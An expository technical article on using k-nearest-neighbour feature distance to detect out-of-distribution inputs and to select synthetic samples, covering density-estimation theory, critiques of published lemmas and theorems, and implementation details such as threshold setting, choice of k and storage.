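# K-nearest-neighbour distance for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and selecting synthetic samples

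## What out-of-distribution detection is, and why distance to training data can help

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a trained model in use receives an input that does not come from the distribution of its training data. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, can only answer with one of those classes. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave such a network a picture from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. The network assigned a confidence of 0.99 to one of its ten classes, compared with 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture, so someone looking only at the confidence would have trusted both answers about equally.

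The same thing can happen whenever a model receives a kind of input that was missing from its training set. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, mentions a medical system faced with a new disease, a driving model faced with an unknown object on the road, and a shop's classifier faced with a new product. A working detector would let the system pass such a case to a person or move to a safe state.

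Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). By this definition, a photo of a dog in unusual light could be OOD even for a classifier trained on dogs. In experiments, OOD inputs usually come from a dataset whose classes do not overlap with the training classes, so any label the classifier could give would be wrong. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) state this narrower definition in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*.

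### Why the classifier's own confidence is a weak alarm

A classifier first computes one number per class, the logit $f_k$, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_l e^{f_l}}$$

The network's class probabilities always sum to 1, and there is no entry for "none of these", so the least confident answer a ten-class network can give is 10% for every class. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) shows an ordinary CIFAR-10 network giving a far more confident answer for a picture of a chimpanzee, although none of the network's classes is an ape.

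Low confidence is also ambiguous. In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Bahri, Jiang and colleagues point out that a softmax output cannot distinguish an ID input that is hard to classify from an OOD input. Some ID inputs are hard even for people. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), more than 2,500 people sorted CIFAR-10's test images into the ten classes, giving about 51 judgments per image, and for some images the judgments were spread over several classes.

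The overconfidence also has a theoretical explanation, given in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). ReLU units replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged, so a network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. An input that moves away from the origin along a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, the logits change linearly, the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit, and the top probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights.

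Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink as the input gets farther from each training point. Far from all the training points, every logit is close to zero, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. A model that computes distances to its training data can therefore become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, where a ReLU classifier may not.

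The argument motivates distance-based detection but does not prove that it works. Pixel values are bounded, so the ReLU theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Their guarantee for radial basis functions concerns distances between raw inputs, but the detectors discussed below measure distances inside the network, and a network may well map two very different pictures to almost the same point.

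### From distance to a decision

The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the feature vector. Penultimate features are the feature vector just before the final classification layer. In the smaller network that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, this vector has 512 entries. They ran all 50,000 training images through the encoder once and stored the resulting vectors. A stored collection like this is called the reference set.

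For a new input with feature vector $z$, sort the reference vectors from nearest to farthest and call the $k$-th one $z_{(k)}$. The k-NN distance is

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

the ordinary straight-line distance to that vector. Suppose the nearest reference vectors lie at distances 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. With $k=1$ the score is 0.1 and the input looks familiar; with $k=3$ it is 0.7, and the single close neighbour no longer decides the matter.

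This approach is based on density, which at a given point is roughly the share of the data that falls in a tiny region around the point, divided by the region's volume. A level set is the region where the density exceeds some chosen value. An ideal detector would use the true density of the ID features to accept inputs inside a level set and reject those outside. The true density is unknown, so the k-NN distance is used as a proxy, because the $k$-th neighbour is closer where the reference vectors are more tightly packed.

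The detector rejects an input as OOD if $r_k(z)$ is above a threshold, and otherwise accepts it as ID. Sun and colleagues negate the distance so that a higher score means "more ID", but the decisions are the same. Developers can set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of a held-out set of ID examples, which they kept out of both training and the reference set. This requires no OOD examples, which matters because nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs the detector will receive.

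Distance-based detection assumes that the encoder maps OOD inputs far from the ID features. Training an encoder to tell cats from dogs, for example, does not ensure that it will do this.

### Counting the mistakes

Take 20 ID test pictures and 10 OOD ones, with a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID pictures:

| | Accepted as ID | Rejected as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ID pictures | 19 | 1 |
| 10 OOD pictures | 3 | 7 |

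FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at this threshold, here 3 out of 10, or 30%, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means ID.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, so it does not depend on one threshold. The example has 20 × 10 = 200 such pairs. The seven rejected OOD pictures all have larger distances than the 19 accepted ID pictures, which makes 7 × 19 = 133 correctly ordered pairs. If five of the seven also have larger distances than the one rejected ID picture, that adds 5 pairs. If the three accepted OOD pictures have larger distances than 15, 12 and 10 of the ID pictures, that adds another 37. The total is then 175, and the AUROC is 175/200 = 87.5%. Random scoring would give 50%.

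Changing the detection score can improve FPR95 but worsen AUROC. Using a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the OOD data, Liu and colleagues found that replacing softmax confidence with an energy score cut FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC also fell, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

Neither figure gives the share of alarms that are correct, because that depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% catches 70 of them and wrongly flags about 495 ID inputs.

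### Rival scores and the usual test data

Four other scores serve as the standard comparisons. Maximum softmax probability is the largest $p_k$, and a low value suggests that the input is OOD. It dates to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), in which Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading softmax probabilities directly as confidence but found that they differ enough on OOD inputs to be useful. ODIN also uses the largest softmax probability, but first divides the logits by a constant called the temperature and adds a small perturbation to the input. Both changes tend to widen the gap between ID and OOD scores. The energy score is $-T\log\sum_k e^{f_k/T}$, where $T$ is also a temperature, and higher values suggest that the input is OOD. It keeps information about the overall size of the logits that softmax discards. In the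 house-number case, the energy score was −7.11, compared with −11.19 for the real CIFAR-10 picture.

Mahalanobis distance is the measure most similar to k-NN distance. It measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class centre, adjusted for how widely the features spread in each direction, and it assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud (an ellipsoid, densest in the middle). Sun and colleagues ran a standard normality test on their features, and the features failed it. The k-NN distance makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, but it requires keeping the reference set available.

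Most experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet as the ID data. The commonly used version of ImageNet has over a million photographs, larger than CIFAR-10's, in 1,000 classes. The OOD pictures come from SVHN, Textures (surface patterns), Places and SUN (two collections of scenes) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For ImageNet, researchers use subsets of the last four whose categories do not overlap with ImageNet's. CIFAR-10 and SVHN pictures are all colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, as *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) records, so a detector has to tell them apart by content, which differs enough to make the task fairly easy. A harder test, called near-OOD, uses inputs that closely resemble the ID classes, such as the chimpanzee from CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10's sister dataset.

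### Where the idea came from

Neighbour distances were used to estimate densities and find outliers long before deep learning. In 1965 Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry showed how to estimate a density from the distance to the $k$-th nearest observation. In 2000 Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim ranked the records in large databases by that distance and reported those with the largest distances as outliers. The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues published in the same year, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so it can identify a point at the edge of a tight cluster as an outlier even when its distances are small in absolute terms.

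Deep networks provided better spaces for measuring distance. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) found the 75 training examples nearest to each test input at every layer of a network, counted how many had a label other than the predicted one, and used the counts to calculate a "credibility" for the prediction. For a network trained on SVHN, predictions on CIFAR-10 images had a mean credibility of 15%, compared with a mean softmax confidence of 52%. But the method uses distance only to find the neighbours, so an input far from all the training data can still have 75 neighbours whose labels match the prediction.

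*Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) used distance itself as the anomaly score, averaging the squared distances from an image to its $k$ nearest training images in the feature space of a network pretrained on ImageNet. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, the mean AUROC was 92.5%, compared with 90.1% for the best competing method. When the normal data covered several classes, the mean AUROC was only 71.7%.

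Sun and colleagues then presented their 2022 paper as the "first study exploring and demonstrating the efficacy" of nearest-neighbour distance for OOD detection. They cite Bergman and colleagues but set that work aside because anomaly detection deals with a single normal class, whereas OOD detection has to work alongside a classifier of many classes. The distinction is fair, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) make a similar one in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, though they add that the fields have much in common and that researchers use the names interchangeably. The fall from 92.5% to 71.7% also suggests that success with one class does not necessarily carry over to several.

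The 2022 paper by Sun and colleagues was not the first to use k-NN distance for OOD detection. In February 2021, Bahri and colleagues had explicitly proposed k-NN distance in the layers of a multi-class classifier as an OOD score, and the 2022 paper does not cite them. In December 2021, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* reported tests of Bergman and colleagues' method on data with many classes. Even CSI, a 2020 method that Sun and colleagues use as a baseline, multiplies the similarity to the nearest training example by the length of the feature vector, according to the table of methods in Salehi and colleagues' survey.

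The idea of using k-NN distance to detect out-of-distribution inputs was already in print before 2022. Bahri and colleagues had tested it with small networks and small images, and on SVHN against CIFAR-10 their distance did worse than softmax confidence until they changed how they trained the classifier. In 2022, Sun and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet and modern architectures, and showed how much its performance depends on rescaling every feature vector to the same length. Their work made k-NN distance a serious competitor to the scores then in use, which is a good reason for the paper's influence.

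### An alarm and a selection rule

The same distance has two uses. It can flag inputs to a deployed model, where a large distance means that someone should check the answer before relying on it. Developers can also compute it for training points or generated samples to choose what a model will learn from. They may make artificial outliers around training points at the sparse edge of the data, push a generator towards sparse regions, or discard generated samples that lie too deep inside the data or too far from it.

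Evidence that distance works for detection isn't automatically evidence that it works for selection. A detector has to rank OOD inputs above ID inputs, while a selection rule often has to make finer distinctions among points that are all supposed to be ID. Bergman and colleagues used a simple form of selection when their training set might contain anomalies: they discarded the half of the images with the largest distances and used the rest as the reference set. A method that generates artificial outliers instead starts from such distant points and treats them as the true edge of the data. Either approach can be right, because a distant point may be an anomaly or a rare but valid member of a class, and distance alone can't distinguish them. If a detector confuses the two, someone makes an unnecessary check or an OOD input is missed, whereas a selection rule's mistake goes into the next model's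 training data.

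## How neighbour distance estimates density

Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry's 1965 formula converts a k-NN distance into a density estimate. In feature spaces with hundreds of dimensions, ranking points by this estimate is still meaningful, but the density values and accuracy guarantees mostly are not.

### From a ball to a density

Take a feature vector $z$ and grow a ball around it until the ball just reaches the $k$-th nearest of the $n$ reference vectors. The ball now holds $k$ of the $n$ vectors, so roughly a share $k/n$ of the ID distribution falls inside it. Dividing that share by the ball's volume gives an estimate of the density at $z$. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which uses density to find inputs that a network is likely to misclassify, writes it as

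$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\,V(r_k(z))}, \qquad V(r) = c_d\, r^d$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In a plane, for example, $c_2 = \pi$. With 1,000 reference vectors in a plane and $k = 10$, a k-NN distance of 0.1 gives a density of 0.01 / 0.0314, or about 0.32. A distance of 0.2 gives a ball with four times the area and a density of about 0.08.

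The formula approximates the ball's true share of the distribution as $k/n$. This share follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on $k$ and $n$. *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) uses this fact and replaces $k$ with $k-1$ in the formula, which removes a small bias. The remaining random error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the density, or 3% for $k = 1{,}000$ and 14% for $k = 50$. The formula also approximates the density at the ball's centre as the average density in the ball. This approximation fails when the density changes a lot within the ball or when part of the ball extends beyond the data.

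Sun and colleagues rescale every feature vector to length 1, so their vectors all lie on the surface of a sphere. The surface of a sphere in $m$ dimensions has only $m-1$ dimensions, just as the Earth's surface has two. Their estimate is therefore

$$\hat p_{in}(z) = \frac{k}{c_b\, n\, r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

with $c_b$ a constant. The area formula behind this is exact for an ordinary sphere ($m = 3$) and otherwise holds approximately for small distances. The area grows with the distance in any case, so the approximation does not affect which of two inputs has the higher estimated density.

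### Why only the ranking is useful

For a fixed encoder, $k$ and reference set, the estimated density falls whenever the distance rises. For any density threshold $t$,

$$\hat p_{in}(z) \ge t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r_k(z) \le \left(\frac{k}{c_b\, n\, t}\right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

A detector set to accept 95% of held-out ID examples makes the same decisions whether it uses the distance or the density estimate, so developers can use the distance directly without calculating $c_b$. Using $k-1$ instead of $k$ in the density estimate doesn't change the decisions either. Distances from reference sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable, because removing reference vectors makes every distance larger unless $k$ shrinks in proportion.

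The density values themselves are almost meaningless in high dimensions. With $m = 512$, as in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a 10% larger distance divides the estimated density by $1.1^{511}$, or about $10^{21}$. Even a 1% larger distance divides it by about 160. If a developer tried to favour sparse regions by sampling training points with probability inversely proportional to estimated density, a point with a 10% larger distance than another would be $10^{21}$ times as likely to be drawn. The sample would consist almost entirely of copies of the point with the largest neighbour distance.

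These huge ratios also depend on the assumption that the features spread out in all 511 directions. If they lie close to a five-dimensional surface, the share of data in a ball grows roughly as $r^5$, and a 10% larger distance means a density only 1.6 times lower. This exponent is called the effective dimension. Developers can estimate it roughly from the neighbour distances. If the 1,000th neighbour is twice as far away as the 31st, doubling the radius multiplied the number of neighbours by about 32, which is $2^5$, so the effective dimension around that point is about five.

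### How accurate the estimate is

To support their estimator, Sun and colleagues give a convergence rate, Lemma A.1, and cite Zhao and Lai for the proof. Zhao and Lai's result is that the average error, added up over the whole region where data can occur, is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The left-hand term covers the error from averaging over a ball of non-zero size, and the right-hand term covers the random error. The result requires the data to occupy a bounded region whose boundary has finite area. Inside the region, the density must stay between a positive minimum and a finite maximum, and must not change too abruptly.

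Lemma A.1 is stronger than what Zhao and Lai prove. Its $o(\cdot)$ notation means that the error shrinks faster than the expression above, whereas they prove only that it shrinks at least as fast, up to a constant. The lemma also concerns the error at a single point, for which Zhao and Lai's bound has an extra term, the probability that the ball crosses the boundary of the data. Finally, according to the lemma, the estimate converges as $k/n$ goes to zero, but $k$ must also grow for the random error to disappear. Sun repeats the lemma unchanged in his 2023 thesis. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) uses the weaker form that Zhao and Lai's theorem supports.

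Even the correct rate is of little help if the dimension is high. Sun and colleagues use $k = 1{,}000$ with about 1.28 million ImageNet training images and $k = 50$ with CIFAR-10's 50,000. For these settings, the term $(k/n)^{1/d}$ takes the following values:

| Dimensions $d$ | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| $m-1$ (2,047 for ImageNet, 511 for CIFAR-10) | 0.997 | 0.987 |

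Each of these values still has to be multiplied by an unknown constant, so they are not percentage errors. With $k$ fixed, halving the term takes 32 times as many reference vectors in 5 dimensions and $2^{2047}$ times as many in 2,047 dimensions. Zhao and Lai prove that, under the same conditions, no estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and k-NN achieves this rate with a suitable $k$.

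Ghosal and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with 50,000 points spread evenly over a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube containing ten of the points needs sides of about 0.996, so a point's neighbourhood covers nearly the full range of every feature. They also cite Beyer and colleagues, who showed in 1999 that under certain conditions the nearest and farthest points become almost equally distant as the number of dimensions grows. If that happened to a network's features, k-NN distance could not be used to distinguish between inputs.

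Trained features are far from evenly spread, though, because training a classifier pulls images of the same class together. Detectors based on k-NN work with 512 or 2,048 features, which is indirect evidence that the effective dimension is much lower. The five dimensions used above are only an illustration. If the features lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, they have no density on the full sphere, and the theory would have to use density along the surface, with the effective dimension in place of $m-1$.

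Ghosal and colleagues tried to reduce the dimension during training by calculating each class's logit from only the features that contribute most to it. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the average FPR95 of k-NN distance fell from 47.21% to 31.25%, while classification accuracy stayed about the same. Using too few features made detection worse because the discarded ones also carried information about OOD inputs. The improvement fits the dimension argument but doesn't prove it, because this training also changes the features themselves. Their theorem doesn't prove it either, because it gives only a lower bound on the gap in average estimated density between dense and sparse regions. That bound gets weaker as the dimension rises, but the actual gap could stay large.

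#### At the edge of the data and beyond it

The estimate is least accurate at the edge of the data, where OOD detection and boundary selection use it. At a flat edge, about half of the ball is empty, so the estimated density is about half the true one. Zhao and Lai prove that if the shape of the region is unknown, no estimator can make its largest error shrink to zero. Gaussian data have no sharp edge, but in their sparse outer regions the ball must be very wide to reach $k$ neighbours, so the average density inside it may differ greatly from the density at its centre.

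The error at the edge can help in finding boundary samples, which are the training points with the largest k-NN distances. If the data are evenly spread, points at a flat edge have larger distances than points in the interior, even though the density is the same. A large distance can therefore indicate an edge, a sparse region or both. The distances at the edge are 41% larger in two dimensions and 15% larger in five, but only 0.14% larger in 511, which is another reason the effective dimension matters.

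The true ID density is zero everywhere outside the region where ID data can occur, so it cannot rank inputs there by how unusual they are, but the k-NN distance still can. If no reference vector lies within 0.5 of an input, its k-NN distance is at least 0.5 for every $k$, regardless of the dimension or the size of the reference set. For inputs that the encoder places far from all the ID features, this bound justifies the detector better than the convergence rate does.

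### What Theorem 6.1 proves

Theorem 6.1 proves a narrower result than Sun and colleagues describe. They say their theory shows that k-NN detection can reject inputs the same way as the "Bayes optimal estimator", the best possible rule for someone who knows all the probabilities.

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs in use are OOD and the rest are ID, with densities $p_{out}$ and $p_{in}$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with features $z$ is ID is

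$$p(\text{ID} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{in}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{in}(z) + \varepsilon\, p_{out}(z)}$$

The optimal rule accepts the input if this probability is at least some value $\beta$, such as 0.5. Because $p_{out}$ is unknown, Sun and colleagues assume that OOD data are spread evenly over the region where ID data are sparse, so $p_{out}$ is a constant $c_0$ there and zero in the dense ID region. Such a distribution is possible because normalised features lie on a sphere, which has a finite area. In unbounded space, a constant density over everything outside the ID region could not integrate to 1.

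The theorem then replaces the true densities with estimates. It uses the k-NN estimate $\hat p_{in}$ for the ID data and a constant $\hat c_0$ for the OOD data, and it puts the border between the dense and sparse regions at

$$t = \frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,\hat c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Let $R$ be the distance at which $\hat p_{in}$ equals $t$. The theorem states that accepting inputs with $r_k(z) \le R$ gives exactly the same decisions as the Bayes rule with estimated densities. Sun and colleagues prove this in one chain of equations, but it is easier to follow as two cases:

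- If $r_k(z) \le R$, the estimated ID density is at least $t$. The input is in the dense region, where the estimated OOD density is zero, so its estimated probability of being ID is 1. Both rules accept it.
- If $r_k(z) > R$, the estimated ID density is below $t$, and the estimated OOD density is $\hat c_0$. Putting these into Bayes' rule and rearranging gives a probability below $\beta$, so both rules reject the input.

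For example, suppose 10% of inputs are OOD, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\hat c_0 = 0.9$. Then $t = 0.1$. If an input's estimated ID density is 0.2, its estimated probability of being ID is 1. At a density of 0.05, the probability is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.09), or one third, and both rules reject the input.

Choosing the border to make the theorem work does little harm. If the border were at some other density $c_1$, the Bayes rule would still accept inputs above a single density threshold, the lower of $c_1$ and $t$. The assumption that OOD data are evenly spread matters much more. Suppose OOD inputs cluster around a point A, where the ID density is 0.2 and the OOD density is 10, and are rare around a point B, where the ID density is 0.05 and the OOD density is 0.01. If 10% of inputs are OOD, an input at A has only a 15% chance of being ID, while an input at B has a 98% chance, so the optimal rule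 rejects A and accepts B. But if the distances reflect the ID density, A has a smaller distance than B, and any distance threshold that accepts B also accepts A.

Real OOD data probably cluster, since pictures of house numbers resemble one another more than they resemble a random sample of everything outside CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot simulate evenly spread OOD data and use a varied collection of datasets instead.

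The proof also doesn't use the convergence rate. It would hold even if $\hat p_{in}$ were a very poor estimate, because both rules use the same estimate and would make the same errors. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the share of real OOD inputs that the detector accepts. It doesn't give a usable threshold either, since $R$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\hat c_0$, which nobody knows in advance. It does give a reason to threshold the distance when nothing is known about where OOD inputs will fall.

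### Density depends on the encoder

Whether points are dense or evenly spread depends on the coordinates. If $x$ is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the density of $x^2$ is 5 at $x = 0.1$ and about 0.56 at $x = 0.9$. Squaring loses no information and makes no value of $x$ rarer, but it changes which values look typical.

The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. If $f$ is a smooth, invertible function that maps $x$ to new coordinates, then

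$$p_{new}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{old}(x)}{\left|\det J_f(x)\right|}$$

where the determinant of $J_f$, the matrix of $f$'s derivatives, measures how much $f$ stretches the volume around $x$. Density falls where the function spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that an invertible map can make any continuous distribution on a convex region uniform, so that all points have the same density. Another map can produce almost any density ranking, including the exact reverse of the original. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even knowing the true density perfectly, in a space with a familiar distribution such as a Gaussian, doesn't guarantee that anomalies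 will have low density.

Their example with real coordinates uses 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels share a tiny range of colours, while the black ones cover a range with 1,000 times the volume, so the two groups have the same density. A perfect density model therefore flags only the dark grey, although a person would pick out the white pixels.

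K-NN distance with $k = 50$ would give a different answer here. The data has only about 16 white pixels, so the 50th neighbour of each one is a black or grey pixel more than 400 units away. Unlike density at a point, the score is sensitive to isolated groups smaller than $k$. With far more pixels and the same $k$, each white pixel would have 50 white neighbours close by, and the distance would give the same answer as the perfect density model. The density estimate would then be better, but the detector would be worse, at least by a human standard.

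Le Lan and Dinh argue that learned features don't remove the problem, even if they contain only information relevant to the task, because an invertible map can rearrange those features too. Their argument is about what is possible. They construct their maps to mislead, and they accept that people rarely design input features to do this. An encoder trained to group images by class may well give distances that match human judgment. But that would be because training supplied information about what counts as similar, and the density formula cannot be used to check whether the encoder learned the right similarities.

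They suggest comparing the ID density with an explicit background density that describes where anomalies are likely to fall. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Using the ID density alone amounts to choosing a uniform background. Sun and colleagues make this choice in Theorem 6.1, where the OOD data are uniform on the sphere of one particular encoder's features. After retraining the encoder, the same assumption would describe a different set of OOD inputs.

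Rescaling one feature can change the result. Suppose that ID features typically vary by 1 in one direction and by 0.01 in another, and that an OOD input differs from the ID data by 0.05 in the narrow direction. That is five times the usual variation, but if the input's $k$-th neighbour is 0.2 away in the wide direction, it raises the distance only from 0.2 to about 0.206. If the narrow feature is multiplied by 100, nearly every reference vector is more than 2 units away. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), a paper on OOD detection for models trained on a single domain, includes a theorem about failures where ID and OOD inputs differ mainly in directions in which the ID features vary little. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for such differences in spread, whereas k-NN distance depends on how the developer prepares the features.

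*Beyond the Class Subspace* also uses the fact that moving a feature vector by some distance changes its k-NN distance by at most that amount. If an encoder places an OOD picture within 0.01 of an ID picture, their k-NN distances differ by at most 0.01, however large the reference set is. Selection also depends on the encoder. A training image that is a boundary sample for one encoder may lie well inside the data for another, so "sparse" describes the image's position in a particular feature space and does not establish that such images are rare in the world.

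## Computing the score and setting the threshold

Once the encoder is fixed, the detector needs no further training. The procedure below follows Sun and colleagues, except that step 4 specifies held-out examples where they say only "ID data". A developer carries out the first four steps once and the last three for every new input.

1. Run the training images through the encoder and keep the penultimate features of each.
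2. Divide every feature vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Store this reference set in an index, a data structure for looking up nearest neighbours.
4. Calculate the k-NN distances of a held-out ID set and choose a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of them.
5. Run the new input through the same encoder and scale its feature vector in the same way.
6. Find its k-NN distance, $r_k(z)$.
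7. Reject the input as OOD if this distance is above the threshold.

Scaling stops the length of a feature vector from affecting the distance. It also links the distance to cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between two vectors. If $u$ and $v$ both have length 1, then

$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

For vectors of length 1, the distance grows as the cosine similarity falls, so both measures rank the neighbours in the same order and the software can use either. *Approximate search with quantized sparse representations* (2016) makes the same point about search in general.

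Step 7 is equivalent to a count, because the k-NN distance is at most $R$ exactly when at least $k$ reference vectors lie within $R$ of the input. With $k = 1{,}000$, for example, the detector accepts a picture if at least 1,000 training pictures lie within the threshold distance.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference set consists of five points on a circle of radius 1, at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees, and $k = 2$. The straight-line distance between two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is $2\sin(\theta/2)$. A test point at 8 degrees has its nearest neighbour at 10 degrees and its second nearest at 5 degrees, which is 3 degrees away, so its score is $2\sin(1.5°) = 0.052$. The reference points can have scores too, as long as each one leaves itself out:

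| Point | Second-nearest reference point | k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|
| Test point at 8° | 5° | 0.052 |
| Test point at 60° | 15° | 0.765 |
| Reference points at 0° and 20° | 10° | 0.174 |
| Reference points at 5°, 10° and 15° | 5° away, on either side | 0.087 |

The test point at 60 degrees stands out. Among the reference points, the two at the ends have the largest distances, so they are the boundary samples.

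A common programming error is to look up a reference point in an index that contains it and forget that its nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero. With $k = 2$, the neighbour returned as second is then the true nearest neighbour, so all five reference points score 0.087 and the boundary samples disappear. With $k = 1$, every reference point scores zero.

The error can also make the threshold too low. Suppose a developer sets the threshold to the largest reference distance. A new point at 22 degrees, only 2 degrees beyond the last reference point, has a distance of 0.122. The correct threshold of 0.174 accepts it, but the mistaken threshold of 0.087 rejects it.

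The remedy is to request $k+1$ neighbours and discard the point itself. The code should identify the point by its position in the index, because an exact duplicate of a training image also has a distance of zero. Without the correction, the software effectively uses $k-1$ neighbours, which hardly matters for $k = 1{,}000$ but ruins the result for $k = 1$ or 2. Cleanlab, a library for finding unusual examples in a dataset, avoids the error when it first scores a dataset. But if the same training vectors are later passed to its scoring function, each vector counts as its own neighbour, according to a comment in the code.

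### Choosing k

Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, choosing from ten values between 1 and 5,000. These values are very different fractions of the training images in a class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so 50 is 1% of a class. CIFAR-100 has 500, so 200 is 40%, and ImageNet has about 1,280 on average, so 1,000 is 78%.

If the encoder gathers each class into a tight cluster, the 1,000th neighbour of an ImageNet picture may well be on the far side of its cluster. The score would then measure how close the picture is to a class as a whole more than how crowded its immediate surroundings are. A large $k$ may also cause the detector to flag most valid members of a small class, because if the class has fewer than $k$ reference images, the $k$-th neighbour has to come from another class.

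To select $k$, Sun and colleagues follow *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which trains detectors on one set of outliers and tests them on others, but they don't describe the validation further. They call their detector "OOD-agnostic" because the threshold depends only on ID data. However, a developer cannot tell from ID distances alone which $k$ best separates ID from OOD inputs, so tuning $k$ for detection requires some OOD examples, real or artificial. Sun and colleagues also compared the ten values of $k$ on their ImageNet test data, and the value chosen by validation gave the lowest FPR95.

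How much $k$ matters seems to vary. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simulated radar images with added noise, then applied k-NN detection to several other sets of images. For one of their networks, the detector flagged 30.3% of real radar images at $k = 1$ but 18.2% at $k = 100$. They consider the differences between $k = 1$, 10 and 100 insignificant, but this one amounts to about 160 of 1,345 images, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

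The score can also be the average distance to all $k$ nearest neighbours. Very close neighbours then lower the score. For example, if the three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, the score is 0.7 with the third distance and 0.47 with the average. Sun and colleagues compared the two scores on ImageNet, using the best $k$ for each, and found that both performed about equally well on average over four OOD datasets. They preferred the $k$-th distance because their theory applies to it.

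### Storage and speed

For ImageNet, the reference set consists of about 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers, and at four bytes per number the total is

$$1.28\times10^6 \times 2{,}048 \times 4 \approx 10.5\times10^9 \text{ bytes}$$

or 10.5 GB. CIFAR-10's 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers take only about 0.1 GB.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a random sample of the reference set would do. They reduced $k$ in proportion, which keeps the distances comparable, so with 1% of the ImageNet vectors they used $k = 10$. The encoder was one trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space:

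| Reference set | k | Storage | FPR95 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | 1,000 | 10.5 GB | 38.47% | 10.47 ms |
| Random 1% | 10 | 0.1 GB | 39.18% | 7.04 ms |

Using the smaller set raises FPR95 by less than one percentage point. With an ordinary classifier, FPR95 was slightly lower than with the full set, at 54.32% compared with 54.68%. Softmax confidence and the energy score also took 7.04 ms per image, so nearly all of that time must be spent running the network. Searching the full reference set adds about 3.4 ms. The detectors based on Mahalanobis distance took 28 to 36 ms.

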